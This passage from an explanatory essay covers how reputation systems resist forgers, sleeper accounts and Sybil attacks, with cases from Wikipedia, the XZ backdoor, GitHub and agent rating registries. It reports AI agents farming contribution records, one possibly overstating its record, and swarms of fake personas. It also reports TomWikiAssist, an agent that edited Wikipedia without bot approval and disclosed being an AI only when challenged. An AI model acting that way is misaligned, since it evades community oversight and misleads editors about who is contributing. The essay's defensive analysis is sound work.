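In the example, the program throws away the equivalent of more than nine of an honest newcomer's first 12 good reports. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest person grows at most with the logarithm of *n*/*c*. Withstanding 10,000 false accounts instead of 100 would therefore take 23 good reports instead of 12. They also prove that any method with the same guarantee must, in the worst case, lose a comparable amount. A program can't tell a well-informed newcomer from a lucky guesser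 until they have made quite a few reports, so it must limit both. To protect itself against an unlimited number of accounts, a community would have to ignore everyone's reports.

The guarantee covers net damage, so a person who has done a lot of good can afterwards do as much harm. It also measures harm as prediction error, so one false report of a protected bird on a building site might add a single unit of error but cost a developer millions. It covers only the immediate effect of each report, although Resnick and Sami note that an attacker could also plan a rating to distort later predictions. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* proposes a later protocol that limits the damage done by each user, whether malicious or incompetent. Such limits are useful because they don't require anyone to judge a stranger's motives.

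### Learning which reports were true

All these schemes depend on eventually learning whether some of the reports were true. The beta rule counts confirmed and refuted reports, and the influence limiter can't adjust anyone's allowance until the truth is known. Space Warps plants images whose answers it already knows. A birdwatching site could use planted images to test the people who identify birds, but it can't stage sightings in the field to test whether a reporter is honest.

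iNaturalist has used experts as the standard. Loarie's team took records that registered experts had identified during the past year, then looked at how the same records stood a year earlier, before the experts could influence anyone. In iNaturalist's *Identification quality experiment update*, which drew on just over 3,000 expert identifications, 92% of the sampled records had the right name, assuming that the experts were always right. For a later and larger experiment, the site chose its judges partly by the reputation they had earned on iNaturalist. iNaturalist acknowledged that this probably explained some of the distrust of the results. If the judges share a mistake with the people they are judging, the experiment will count it as a correct answer.

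A community can also stop learning by acting on its own scores. Chard and colleagues simulated a group of AI agents in which some always gave wrong answers, and measured how well Cairn detected them on a scale from 0 to 1. Detection was almost perfect when agents chose their partners at random. It fell to 0.07 when they dealt only with partners that already had good scores, because nobody dealt with the suspected liars any more, so no new evidence about them came in. Reviewers create the opposite gap when they approve work from familiar names without checking it, because they stop collecting evidence about the people they trust most.

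Random checks would help to close this gap. If reviewers examined a random 2% of all reports, regardless of each person's score, they would have an 86% chance of checking at least one of a forger's 98 fabricated reports. But they would also need something to compare that report with, and a robin reportedly seen last month has usually left no trace.

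## Accounts that earn trust in order to abuse it

If reviewers rarely check reports from familiar names, a patient forger can use a sleeper account to become a familiar name.

Any reputation that helps a community is also valuable to a forger. Suppose reviewers accept 5% of a stranger's false reports but 80% of a trusted person's. If a forger earns $1,000 from each accepted report, an average attempt earns $50 from a new account and $800 from a trusted one, so a trusted reputation adds $750 to a single attempt. A community could remove that advantage by checking everyone equally, but then reputation would no longer save reviewers any time. The defence therefore depends on making a trusted reputation cost more to build than a forger can gain by abusing it.

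### Wikipedia's ladder

The English Wikipedia's public page on user access levels lists the requirements an account must meet to gain standing, and the April 2024 version also gives the number of accounts that had met them.

| Level | Requirement | Main rights | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoconfirmed | 4 days and 10 edits | Create articles, rename pages, upload files, edit semi-protected pages | About 2.38 million, mostly inactive |
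| Extended confirmed | 30 days and 500 edits | Edit pages with stronger protection | 70,049 |
| Administrator | Approval by other editors after a long discussion | Delete and protect pages, block users, grant and remove most rights | 861 |

Ten edits take an evening, which is enough to deter someone who only wants to insult a celebrity on their page. Wikipedia created extended confirmed status, which requires 500 edits, mainly to enforce rulings by its Arbitration Committee, an elected panel that handles the worst disputes. Wikipedia's rough guide to extended confirmed protection still listed that threshold in March 2026. A banned editor can return under a new name, but needs another 500 edits before they can edit the protected pages.

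Established accounts also face less scrutiny. Some pages have "pending changes" protection, which hides a newcomer's edit from most readers until a reviewer approves it. An autoconfirmed account's edit normally appears at once. Another 4,781 accounts held a right called autopatrolled, which marks their new articles as checked without anyone looking at them.

### The price of a replacement

Suppose Wikipedia's editors always discover a false statement eventually and ban the account that added it. The ban deters a forger only if replacing the account costs more than the forger gains from the false statement. If each of the account's 500 edits takes a person $5 worth of effort, replacing it costs $2,500, so a publicist who would gain $1,000 from a false sentence has no reason to sacrifice the account. If an agent makes each edit for 1 cent, replacing the account costs $5 and the publicist comes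 out $995 ahead.

The $5 figure for human effort is only illustrative, but 1 cent is realistic for a simple edit by an agent. At Google's promotional rate for Gemini 3.7 Flash, reading 10,000 tokens and writing 500 costs about 1 cent.

If editors catch only half of such statements, the expected loss is $1,250 for the person and $2.50 for the agent. Raising the threshold to 2,000 edits is a poor answer because an honest newcomer would have to put in another $7,500 worth of effort, while the agent's operator would pay only another $15. Wikipedia would need to require 250,000 edits to make the agent's account as expensive as the person's used to be.

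The agent can't just fill its record with trivial edits, because administrators sometimes withdraw extended confirmed status from people who reach it that way. If it corrects 500 real spelling mistakes, Wikipedia gets some benefit, but the harm is greater if the next edit accuses a living person of a crime. Volunteers would also need more than four hours to review the 500 edits at 30 seconds each.

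Nobody can shorten the 30-day wait, so it stops a forger who suddenly wants to change a page in this week's news. But an operator can open many accounts at once. A hundred cost about $500 in edits and are ready as soon as one would be. An operator who opens a new account every day will have another one ready each day after the first month.

### Zhemao's Russian history

Even before AI could help them, people kept up false records for years. In 2010 an editor of the Chinese Wikipedia who called herself Zhemao began adding invented details about Heshen, a Qing dynasty official. She turned to Russian history in 2012, and over the next decade she wrote more than 200 interlinked articles that mixed real people and places with invented events. One described the soil and refining methods of a silver mine at Kashin, a real town that had no such mine. Another, almost as long as a novel, covered three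 invented Tatar uprisings in the 17th century and included a map she had made.

Zhemao claimed to have a doctorate from Moscow State University, a diplomat for a father and a Russian husband. She used at least four other accounts to fake support for her work, and talked to one of them. One of these accounts had edits going back to 2010, although she had only taken it over in 2019. The Chinese Wikipedia made her article on the Soviet deportation of Chinese people a "featured article", its highest grade, and versions of it appeared in English, Arabic and Russian. In early 2022 a veteran editor gave her an award.

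That June the Chinese novelist Yifan came across the silver mine while researching a book. The Russian Wikipedia had much shorter articles on Zhemao's subjects, or none, and a citation about medieval mining led to an article on modern automated mines. Russian speakers who helped Yifan found that some of the cited pages and editions didn't exist. Zhemao apologised and said she was a housewife with no advanced degree who wasn't fluent in Russian or English. She had made things up to fill the gaps in machine translations, then invented more articles to support the earlier ones. Volunteers blocked her accounts, deleted most of the articles and went through her edits to more than 300 pages.

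Zhemao was inventing things almost from the start, so she wasn't strictly a sleeper. Her good record consisted of false work that nobody had compared with its sources. Other editors checked that she cited sources and hadn't obviously plagiarised, but they trusted that the obscure books supported what she wrote. A thorough check of almost any of these articles could have exposed her years earlier, so random checks are a good defence against someone like her. The threat of a ban was a weaker defence. She said she had created the extra accounts out of loneliness, and nothing suggests she was waiting to tell one valuable lie.

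### Jia Tan and the XZ backdoor

Random checks would have done much less against "Jia Tan", who made mostly useful contributions to XZ Utils for more than two years. XZ Utils compresses files and comes with most Linux systems. Its main developer, Lasse Collin, maintained it as an unpaid hobby.

Jia Tan sent Collin a first, harmless change in October 2021. The next year, other little-known accounts complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and pressed Collin to bring in another maintainer, someone who can approve changes and publish new versions. Collin replied that his health limited what he could do. He gradually handed Jia Tan more of the work, and by March 2023 Jia Tan was publishing official releases. The accounts that had complained disappeared, and many investigators suspect they were part of the same scheme.

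In February 2024 Jia Tan hid a backdoor in XZ that let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on an affected machine through OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. Test editions of several Linux systems had already adopted the compromised version when Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, noticed that logins were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to XZ and announced the backdoor on 29 March 2024, before it had reached most of the servers that could have received it. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

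If the scheme took a third of a skilled developer's time for 28 months, at $150,000 a year, it would have cost about $117,000. That is a lot for a lone criminal but little for a government that wants a way into servers around the world. Losing the account hardly mattered, because one success would have repaid the investment. A cap on influence would have helped only if it were very tight, since by 2024 Jia Tan had done a lot of good to set against the harm.

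### Agents with contribution records

An agent can now do much of the routine programming that earned Jia Tan a good name. Most open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, keep that code on GitHub. An outsider proposes a change by sending a pull request, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it. GitHub displays these contributions on the person's profile. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, a January 2026 study, suggests that a contributor's reputation affects whether maintainers merge agent-written changes, as it did with human-written ones. People who use agents therefore have the same reason to build a reputation as people who write the code themselves.

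Some people padded their records before agents became good at programming. Pursell (2024), in *Reputation Farming Using Closed Github Issues / PRs*, relayed maintainers' reports of accounts that commented on or approved discussions and pull requests that were already closed.

In February 2026 an agent calling itself Kai Gritun emailed Nolan Lawson, who maintains a database called PouchDB, and offered to contribute. According to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026), the agent cited at least six merged pull requests in one project, OpenClaw. The same article says it made 23 commits, or saved changes, across 22 projects. Those figures are hard to reconcile, because 23 commits across 22 projects leave at most two for any one project. Either the counts cover different things or the agent exaggerated its record.

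Lawson's employer, the security company Socket, warned that agents able to send so many pull requests could prepare the way for attacks on important software. Socket has a commercial interest in that warning, and the agent had told Lawson that it was an AI, which an account building trust for a later attack would be unlikely to do. But the case shows how quickly an agent can gain small amounts of reputation.

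Other accounts are harder to interpret. The maintainer Neil (2026) describes one that suddenly became active after being almost inactive since 2018. Neil suspects that many people use AI to improve their GitHub profiles because recruiters look at them. Simon DeDeo reported on the forum LessWrong that an account with a doubtful claim to work for Microsoft was sending pull requests to unrelated projects, including one for managing festivals. DeDeo couldn't tell whether a person or an agent was running it. Someone who wants a job and someone planning an attack in two years would build much the same record, so the record does little to help a maintainer tell them apart.

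### How maintainers responded

Maintainers have mostly tried to reduce the number of pull requests. GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) describes settings that let projects accept pull requests only from approved collaborators or turn them off. In June GitHub also capped how many an outsider can have open in one project. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* acknowledges that the cap does nothing about an account that spreads its work over hundreds of projects.

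Since October 2026, projects have been able to exempt accounts from the pull request cap once the accounts reach a chosen age or a chosen number of merged pull requests in that project. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, argues that these limits address volume but not trust. Trusted accounts published the XZ backdoor and the malicious releases of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through software packages. Chiang is right that a minimum age wouldn't have stopped Jia Tan, the account behind the XZ backdoor. But the exemption only allows an account to send more pull requests, and a maintainer still has to accept each one.

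The developers of Godot, free software for making games, went further. The Godot Foundation's *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026) requires anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests to get permission before proposing a new feature. The project automatically bans autonomous agents, and a human must approve every change. Even without the ban, Kai Gritun's 23 commits in 22 projects probably wouldn't have qualified it to propose features without permission. An agent that concentrated on Godot and hid what it was could qualify after four successful fixes, but a maintainer would have reviewed all four.

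MacManus (2026), in *PRs NOT Welcome*, reports that two other projects, tldraw and Flue, refuse all outside pull requests, partly because most are AI-generated, and that their maintainers use their own agents instead. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, kept accepting pull requests, but in January 2026 they stopped paying for reports of security flaws, after the share that proved genuine had fallen from more than 15% to below 5%, according to Chiang.

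### What the defences cost honest newcomers

Distrusting new accounts is the easiest defence, but it does the least against sleepers, which are no longer new when they attack. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose studied 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had flagged as low-quality AI work. Pipeline Mag's *Open Source Triages AI Slop by Sender, Not Code, and Newcomers Pay* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the study, reports that projects closed about 98% of them without merging, typically within six hours. In 94 cases the stated reason was the author's profile. One project's automated checker warns maintainers about new accounts. Only 4.1% of the authors protested, which suggests most of the decisions were fair, although a discouraged beginner may leave without protesting.

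Giving more weight to recent conduct helps newcomers catch up. Under the beta rule with fading, ten confirmed reports raise a newcomer's score to 0.88, close to the 0.92 of a veteran with a perfect record. But a sleeper catches up just as quickly, and its recent conduct looks excellent until its first lie. Fading helps mainly after that lie, because years of earlier good work no longer outweigh it.

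Standing can also lapse. *Staying Evergreen* (Mohler, 2026) describes how GitHub automated its reviews of which outside collaborators should keep their access to shared code. Letting standing lapse helps against old accounts that someone revives, buys or steals, but it is less useful against an agent that never stops working. Requiring 20 edits a month to keep an account's rights would take $100 worth of a person's effort but cost an agent's operator 20 cents. The people most likely to lose their standing would be honest contributors who had been ill, had a baby or are only active for part of the year, such as those who only watch birds in spring.

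A community can limit rights to one subject or one kind of work. Wikipedia's template editors can change protected templates, which are blocks of text or code that many pages share, but they don't gain an administrator's other powers. Under a subject limit, 500 spelling corrections in articles about football wouldn't let an account edit protected medical pages. GitHub's exemption for merged pull requests works this way because it counts only work in the same project, whereas an account's age is the same in every project. But these limits would have hindered Jia Tan and Zhemao little, because Jia Tan needed only one project and Zhemao stayed mostly in one field. Honest contributors would have to start again whenever they took up a new subject, and in a small field they might find nobody able to judge their work.

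Second approval is the strongest of these defences, because a reviewer examines the harmful act itself instead of the record of the person behind it. If each of two reviewers misses one bad change in ten, both will miss only one in a hundred, provided that the second doesn't just defer to the first. A second approval might have stopped the false advance at Myrnohrad, which someone with editing rights put on the map without approval. Wikipedia's pending changes system offers little protection against sleepers because it holds back newcomers' edits and lets those from established accounts through. A community has to require approval for its trusted members' actions too, at least for those that could do serious damage.

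When no second reviewer is available, a delay can partly substitute for one. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) explains that its automatic updating tool now waits three days before proposing a new release, so that someone has time to notice a malicious one. The tool still proposes security fixes immediately. Three days would have been too short for XZ, since Freund announced the backdoor almost five weeks after it first appeared in a release.

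Approval also takes time that people could spend teaching beginners. The Godot Foundation says that reviewing is rewarding when it helps to train a future maintainer, and demoralising when the advice goes to a machine. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) warns that agents could take over the simple tasks that newcomers learn from. It also cites a survey in which 81.7% of the public quantum-computing projects depended on a single contributor for maintenance.

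A project that refuses all outside code would keep out attackers like Jia Tan, but *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (2026) asks whether such a project can still find new maintainers. A project with one maintainer can't get a second approver without trusting a newcomer, and Collin was in that position when Jia Tan offered to help.

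## One operator with many accounts

In a Sybil attack, one operator poses as several people. Zhemao's extra accounts were a small Sybil attack, and the accounts that pressed Lasse Collin to accept help with XZ probably were too. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) introduced the term, which comes from a book about a woman said to have many personalities.

Extra accounts let an operator outvote honest reporters, replace banned accounts, and divide false reports among so many accounts that none looks suspicious. Operators who ran hundreds of accounts by hand often reused the same text or posted at the same hours, which helped investigators catch them. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, Science, 2026) argues that AI agents remove this weakness. Each invented person can keep its own memory and writing style while the group works towards one goal and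 adjusts to how real people respond. The article is a warning with policy proposals and doesn't measure a real swarm. However, eBird failed to notice 196 invented birders who were far less varied than the invented people the article describes.

If reviewers can't recognise fake accounts by their behaviour, a community has to make accounts hard to obtain or restrict what new ones can do. Three mathematical results show the limits of each approach.

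### Why an open system can't count people

Douceur describes a network whose members know each other only through messages, with no authority to certify that each account belongs to a different member. His other assumptions favor defenders, since every message arrives and attackers can't break the encryption.

In such a network, members can prove that two accounts have different owners only by setting a task that one owner couldn't do alone. For example, they could ask every account to solve a computing puzzle within a minute. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the member with the slowest computer, so an attacker with 50 times as much computing power can answer for 50 accounts. The members also have to test every account at the same moment. Otherwise the attacker can use the same computer to solve the puzzle for one account after another, without limit.

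Vouching doesn't stop one operator from running many accounts. Suppose the network accepts any account that ten members vouch for. An attacker who gets ten accounts in can use them to vouch for as many more as they like. Even an attacker who can pass only one test at a time can get many accounts in if members test newcomers at different times. With 1,000 honest members, the attacker can appear under a different name before each of 100 groups of ten, and all 100 names will then have ten honest members vouching for them.

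A network without an authority can therefore prevent the attack only if its members have nearly equal resources, test all accounts at the same time, and accept a new account only when the number of members vouching for it exceeds the number of attackers. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic in a large system.

Human attention once came closer to meeting the equal-resources condition than computing power did, because nobody has more than 24 hours in a day. A site that required an hour of careful work for each new account would have limited a lone operator to perhaps ten accounts a day. An operator with AI agents can do that work for thousands of accounts at once.

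Many sites rely on an authority without calling it one. Douceur's example is a storage system that identifies computers partly by their internet addresses, which a central body allocates. A site that texts a code to each new user relies on phone companies in the same way. The accounts that sell for about 10 cents show that this protection is weak.

### Why newcomers start at a disadvantage

Even if a community can't tell how many people are behind its accounts, it can keep track of how each account has behaved. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied how much this helps when anyone can start again under a new name.

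In their model, players meet in random pairs each round, and each player either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators earn 1 point each. A cheater who meets a cooperator earns 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Two cheaters earn nothing. Everyone can see the past moves made under each name. Some players leave every round, and newcomers replace them.

When names are permanent, players can deter cheating by refusing to cooperate with anyone who cheated in the previous round. A player who can freely change names, though, can cheat, collect 2 points and return as a newcomer with no record. The players could threaten to stop cooperating with everybody as soon as anyone cheats, but then a single vandal or mistake would end cooperation for everyone.

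A sturdier arrangement is to make newcomers "pay their dues", which in the model means letting veterans sometimes cheat them. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement can do much better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes. A veteran can gain an extra point by cheating and then return under a new name. To deter this, the veteran must expect to lose at least as much by being new, so veterans have to be better off than newcomers. The least wasteful way to create that gap is to transfer points from newcomers to veterans. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the dues reduce the community's earnings to about 5% below what full cooperation would earn.

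On eBay, a seller may wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but send goods to an established buyer immediately. New sellers accept lower prices until they build a reputation. *Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems* (Tang, 2008) cites a field experiment in which an established seller earned 8.1% more under their usual name than under new ones.

The result supports Adler and de Alfaro's reluctant decision to start WikiTrust newcomers near zero. But the model fits reporting communities badly in two ways. It assumes that everyone sees who cheated, whereas an invented robin sighting usually leaves no sign of cheating. It also assumes that the dues are a burden on newcomers, but they hardly burden an agent's operator.

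### Scores that treat all accounts alike

Many reputation scores depend only on how accounts rate or link to each other. One example is PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages by the links between them. As Traupman explains, such a score is symmetric if relabelling the accounts leaves every reputation unchanged, which means no account gets special treatment.

Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005) that no symmetric score can prevent an operator from climbing the ranking with invented accounts, unless it ranks everyone equally. The proof works by copying the whole community. Suppose 1,000 members rate each other and Maria has the highest score. The operator opens 1,000 accounts, one for each member, and has them rate each other exactly as the real members do. Maria and her copy differ only in their labels, so a symmetric score must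 treat them equally. The operator now has an account tied for first place, which would cost $100 if accounts were 10 cents each.

Few operators would need to copy every account. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, notes that the impossibility result holds even if each operator can add only one account. But the result applies only to scores built from what accounts report about each other. Space Warps, for example, plants pictures whose answers are already known, so a thousand copies agreeing with each other can't change those answers.

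A score can avoid the theorem's result if the community, or each member separately, chooses some accounts to trust and measures everyone else's reputation from them. One method limits how much trust can flow through each link between accounts. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) illustrates this with two honest agents who each extend 10 units of trust to an attacker's accounts. The attacker creates four more accounts and gives the links between them a capacity of 1,000. This gains the attacker no extra trust, because all trust from the honest agents must still cross the first two links, which together carry at most 20 units. The proof for larger networks works in the same way.

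Such a score keeps invented accounts from raising the operator's total, but Loiseau points out that they may still improve the operator's rank. An operator who passes trust to a higher-ranked rival can cut that link and overtake the rival. Ranking accounts by their shortest path from a trusted account prevents this, because any account that depends on the operator's link is already further from the trusted account than the operator is.

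The protection depends on honest members choosing their links well. Once Collin trusted Jia Tan's account, Jia Tan didn't need a thousand others. Measuring reputation outward from trusted accounts also leaves an honest stranger with none until someone already connected to those accounts notices them.

### Agents that rate each other

AI agents now use reputation scores to choose which other agents to pay. ERC-8004 is a standard for public agent registries on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single organisation controls. Anyone can rate a registered agent except its owner or authorised operator. The owner can get around this rule by opening another wallet, which the registry treats as unrelated.

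In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every rating on three blockchains from the launch in January and February 2026 until 13 May. They traced where each rater's wallet got its first money and flagged groups of wallets first funded from the same source.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Raters flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
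| Rated agents left with no feedback after removing flagged raters | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

Ethereum kept more of its feedback because the flagged raters there wrote only 41% of the ratings, compared with over 90% on the other two blockchains.

A common source of money doesn't prove that one operator controls the wallets. Unrelated people could share a source if they used the same currency exchange or if a platform had set up their wallets. But the raters' behaviour makes coordination more likely. The largest groups rated many agents one after another, reusing the same scores and labels. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence that the rater had ever paid or used the agent.

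The scoring made matters worse because the registry's built-in summary is a plain average of ratings that can be almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but the typical agent would still need only one more perfect rating to average 90.

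ERC-8004's designers expected others to build services that filter the ratings, and they warned that unfiltered averages were open to Sybil attacks. The sums at stake were also small. Among the agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median agent had received 70 cents, though that is still 259 times the cost of a rating. The study doesn't establish whether anyone lost money by relying on the scores.

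### Trust that follows a buyer's spending

In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) instead measure reputation outward from each buyer. They worked at Circle, which issues USDC, the digital dollar that agents use for most of these payments. Their data cover 66 million payments worth $6.1 million through x402, a system that lets software pay for online services automatically.

Suppose an agent has spent $4 with a translation service. Another customer has spent $8 there and $8 with a weather service that the agent has never used. In the simplest version of Anduin, trust flows from the agent to the translation service, then to the other customer and on to the weather service. The smallest payment along that path is $4, so the weather service scores 4.

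An operator promoting a fake weather service can invent a thousand customers who pay it and lose only the fees, because the money moves between the operator's own wallets. These payments earn the service no trust from the agent until the invented customers also spend money with services the agent already uses. Ramji and colleagues prove that the fake service's score can't exceed the amount the invented customers spend with those services, however many accounts the operator creates. Trust can reach the fake service only through that spending, just as it could pass only through the two links in the AgentValve example.

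They then simulated attacks on 813 buyers. For comparison, they used a common method that recommends services based on how many of their customers share a provider with the buyer. The table gives the lowest cost of getting a fake service to a given position in every buyer's list.

| Position | Counting shared customers | Best version of Anduin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $358 | $8,259 | 23 |
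| Top 5 | $138 | $1,661 | 12 |
| Top 10 | $100 | $1,145 | 11 |
| Top 25 | $50 | $554 | 11 |

The extra protection barely reduced accuracy. Anduin's top-ranked service was the one the buyer chose next for 22.8% of buyers, compared with 23.2% for the simpler count. However, the much-quoted factor of 23 applies only to first place, and an agent that compares several suggestions before buying gets about half that protection.

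An attacker can also target a richer buyer. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and reaching first place in that buyer's list alone would cost $291. Some of that money may not be wasted, since it pays for real services that the attacker might use.

The guarantee assumes the attacker owns none of the services the buyer already pays. A sleeper could get around the guarantee by selling an honest service for a few months and then using its customers' trust to promote a fake one. New services have no rating until a connected customer tries them, and new buyers get no recommendations. The 813 buyers were also unusual, because they were the only ones among 136,646 who came back within 30 days and tried an established service that was new to them.

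AgentValve uses the same idea to limit losses instead of ranking services. Each payment temporarily uses up trust along its route. A good outcome frees that trust for later payments, while a complaint destroys it. Zhang and colleagues tested the limit with up to 10,000 invented identities, and the honest agents' possible losses stayed within it. Malicious buyers could destroy honest agents' trust by complaining about good services, so the design makes them earn trust first by paying honest sellers and limits how much damage each dollar can do.

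### Drivers who don't exist

Birders and storm spotters don't pay each other, so they would need some other link that is hard to fake. A study of Waze, a navigation app that uses drivers' phones to detect traffic, suggests using physical meetings as that link.

In *Ghost Riders*, Gang Wang, Bolun Wang and colleagues (2018) wrote software that imitated phones in moving cars. A single simulated phone could make Waze report false congestion or a false accident and reroute real drivers. An attacker with many simulated cars could also track real users, because the app shows nearby drivers to each other.

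The proposed defence is to have phones keep a signed record when they come close enough to connect directly. Over time these records form a network of devices that have met. An attacker can fake any number of meetings between imaginary cars, but can't record one with a real driver unless someone carries a phone onto the road. Waze could then start from phones it trusts and measure how closely other devices are connected to them. In simulations this exposed most large groups of imaginary cars, because few links connected them to real traffic.

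An attacker could drive around with a few real phones and collect genuine links for the rest of the fleet. That would take time and fuel and add only a few links. An AI agent can't avoid the driving by writing better text.

The same method could work at popular birdwatching sites, where many people meet on a Saturday morning. It would work poorly for a lone birder on a remote island or the only spotter on a country road, whose reports may be the most valuable. It would also create a record of who had been near whom. Waze might keep such a record private, but if people filming a crackdown in Iran used the method, the police could find the record and use it to identify witnesses.

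### Making identities scarce

Communities can also try to limit how many accounts each person gets. Vouching, deposits, personhood credentials and state identity all do this to some extent, but they burden honest people differently.

Vouching by existing members needs no documents and can leave a newcomer anonymous to the public. It works best when members have limited trust to give and lose some of it if a newcomer they vouched for misbehaves. Otherwise, as Douceur showed, a few bad members can admit an unlimited number of accounts. Vouching shuts out people who know no members, such as a teenager who takes up birdwatching alone or a witness in a country where the community has no contacts. It also reveals who knows whom. A member can vouch for a real friend who then lets an agent run the account, and the original vouching would not show the change.

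Anyone who can pay a deposit can join, but $20 is trivial for some people and several days' wages for others. Friedman and Resnick give the example of wealthy players who care only a hundredth as much about each dollar as poor players do. A fee large enough to stop the wealthy from cheating would cost the poor far more than they could gain by joining.

A refundable deposit is even less of a burden for a patient operator. Deposits of $20 on a thousand accounts would tie up $20,000, but at 5% interest this costs only $1,000 a year unless the operator is caught. Someone also has to decide when a reporter forfeits the deposit. If reviewers sometimes mistake honest errors for fabrication, cautious birders will stop reporting rarities. Paying by card usually reveals a name to the payment company, but an agent with its own digital wallet can pay the deposit without borrowing anyone's identity. *Who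 Watches the Watchmen*, a review of ways to prove that an account belongs to a unique person, objects that deposits allocate influence by money rather than by person.

Personhood credentials are meant to give each person one account without revealing who they are. Friedman and Resnick described an early version, called a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. They explain it with an envelope and carbon paper, though in practice it uses encryption instead. A woman writes a pseudonym on a sheet, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper and signs the outside with her real name. An official checks that she hasn't applied before and signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the official's signature onto the sheet, so she can show that the pseudonym is genuine even though the official hasn't seen it. She should wait a while before using it, because otherwise the official could match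 it to the latest applicant.

Someone still has to check that nobody applies twice. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* says this takes a manual or in-person process, which can be slow and expensive for a large system. It also says the issuer has to find and cancel stolen credentials. The envelope makes finding and cancelling them harder, because the issuer doesn't know which pseudonym belongs to the victim.

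World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, scans applicants' irises to check whether they have applied before. This excludes people who live far from a scanner, refuse to be scanned, or live in a country that has restricted the project. Kenya suspended it in 2023, and Spain ordered it to stop collecting data in 2024. The press reported in 2023 that buyers in China could get accounts verified with other people's irises for as little as $30. One hundred phone-verified accounts cost about $10. At $30 each, 100 iris-verified accounts cost $3,000, which would stop a hobbyist and many publicists, but few states.

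A person who lends a credential to an agent risks losing it for good. That risk deters keen birders, who want to keep birding under a trusted name. But most people will never use eBird, so they could rent out their one eBird identity and lose nothing they value. Friedman and Resnick suggest that several communities could share one identifier, so that a ban from one might lead to bans from the others. The loss would then matter to more people, but each community could also see what a member did in the others.

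State identity is the strictest of these methods and the easiest to set up where a government already runs a digital identity service. Ukraine's ePPO app lets people report drones and missiles by pointing a phone towards them and pressing a button. Its eVorog chatbot collects sightings of Russian troops. Both require users to log in through Diia, the government's app for identity documents, so one person can't easily report through many accounts. Officials can also trace a false report to a named citizen, who may face prosecution.

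That suits a wartime government that wants reports within minutes and has no time to build each reporter's reputation. But it excludes most foreigners, along with Ukrainians who have no smartphone or suitable documents. People under occupation may have the best view of Russian troops, but they run the greatest risk if a soldier finds the chatbot on their phone. Reporters are also not anonymous to their own government, even if the public never learns their names.

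A Diia login shows whose identity is in use but doesn't show who or what wrote the report. A citizen who sympathises with Russia could hand a logged-in phone to an agent, and an occupying soldier could force someone to unlock one. If the software couldn't fake the phone's location and direction, those readings would limit which lies were plausible.

Checking government-issued identity gives the least protection when the operator is a government. Ukraine can rely on Diia because its own government issues the identities and wants accurate reports. An international database such as eBird would have to accept documents from many governments, any of which could issue a thousand identities to people who don't exist.

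## AI agents as contributors, declared and undeclared

A community that limits everyone to one account must still decide who is responsible for an account run by an AI agent. Blocking an account stops it from submitting more reports, and the threat of a block makes a person careful because they could lose years of work. An agent has no such stake, so a block influences what it does next only if someone who controls it cares about the account.

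A person who uses an AI tool and posts the result is as accountable as any other reporter. The Wikipedia editor Tilman Bayer had GPT-5 check each day's featured article, and it flagged 56 possible errors in a month, according to *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence*. If Bayer had put a wrong correction into an article, other editors would have held Bayer responsible. A declared agent with a named operator makes its own edits, so editors may have to persuade the operator as well as block the account. If an agent poses as a person, editors can act only against its account, which the operator can replace for a few dollars.

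### TomWikiAssist

In the first week of March 2026, a new account called TomWikiAssist began editing the English Wikipedia. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the fullest account of the case, describes edits on AI safety and long-term forecasting, including several new articles. The agent's own list, quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, includes Long Bets, Constitutional AI and Scalable Oversight. Volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March.

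The agent replied that it was built on Anthropic's model Claude and ran on OpenClaw, an open-source tool for running agents. It then put a notice on its user page declaring that an AI agent operated the account. It apparently made these disclosures only after editors had challenged it. Ilyas Lebleu, an administrator who edits as Chaotic Enby, blocked the account for running an unapproved bot, according to ForkLog. In *The Interrogation* (2026), a post on its blog, the agent called the block fair because it hadn't applied for approval.

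Less than a week later Lebleu returned to ask what the account was for. Blocked accounts can usually still write on their own talk page, and the agent answered at length, naming its operator. Editors asked who the operator was, whether this was a research project, and whether he had told the agent to edit Wikipedia. According to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026), the agent said it had been following a general instruction to edit but had chosen the articles and made the changes without human approval. The operator gave a consistent account in Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026), saying he had told the agent to contribute to articles it found interesting.

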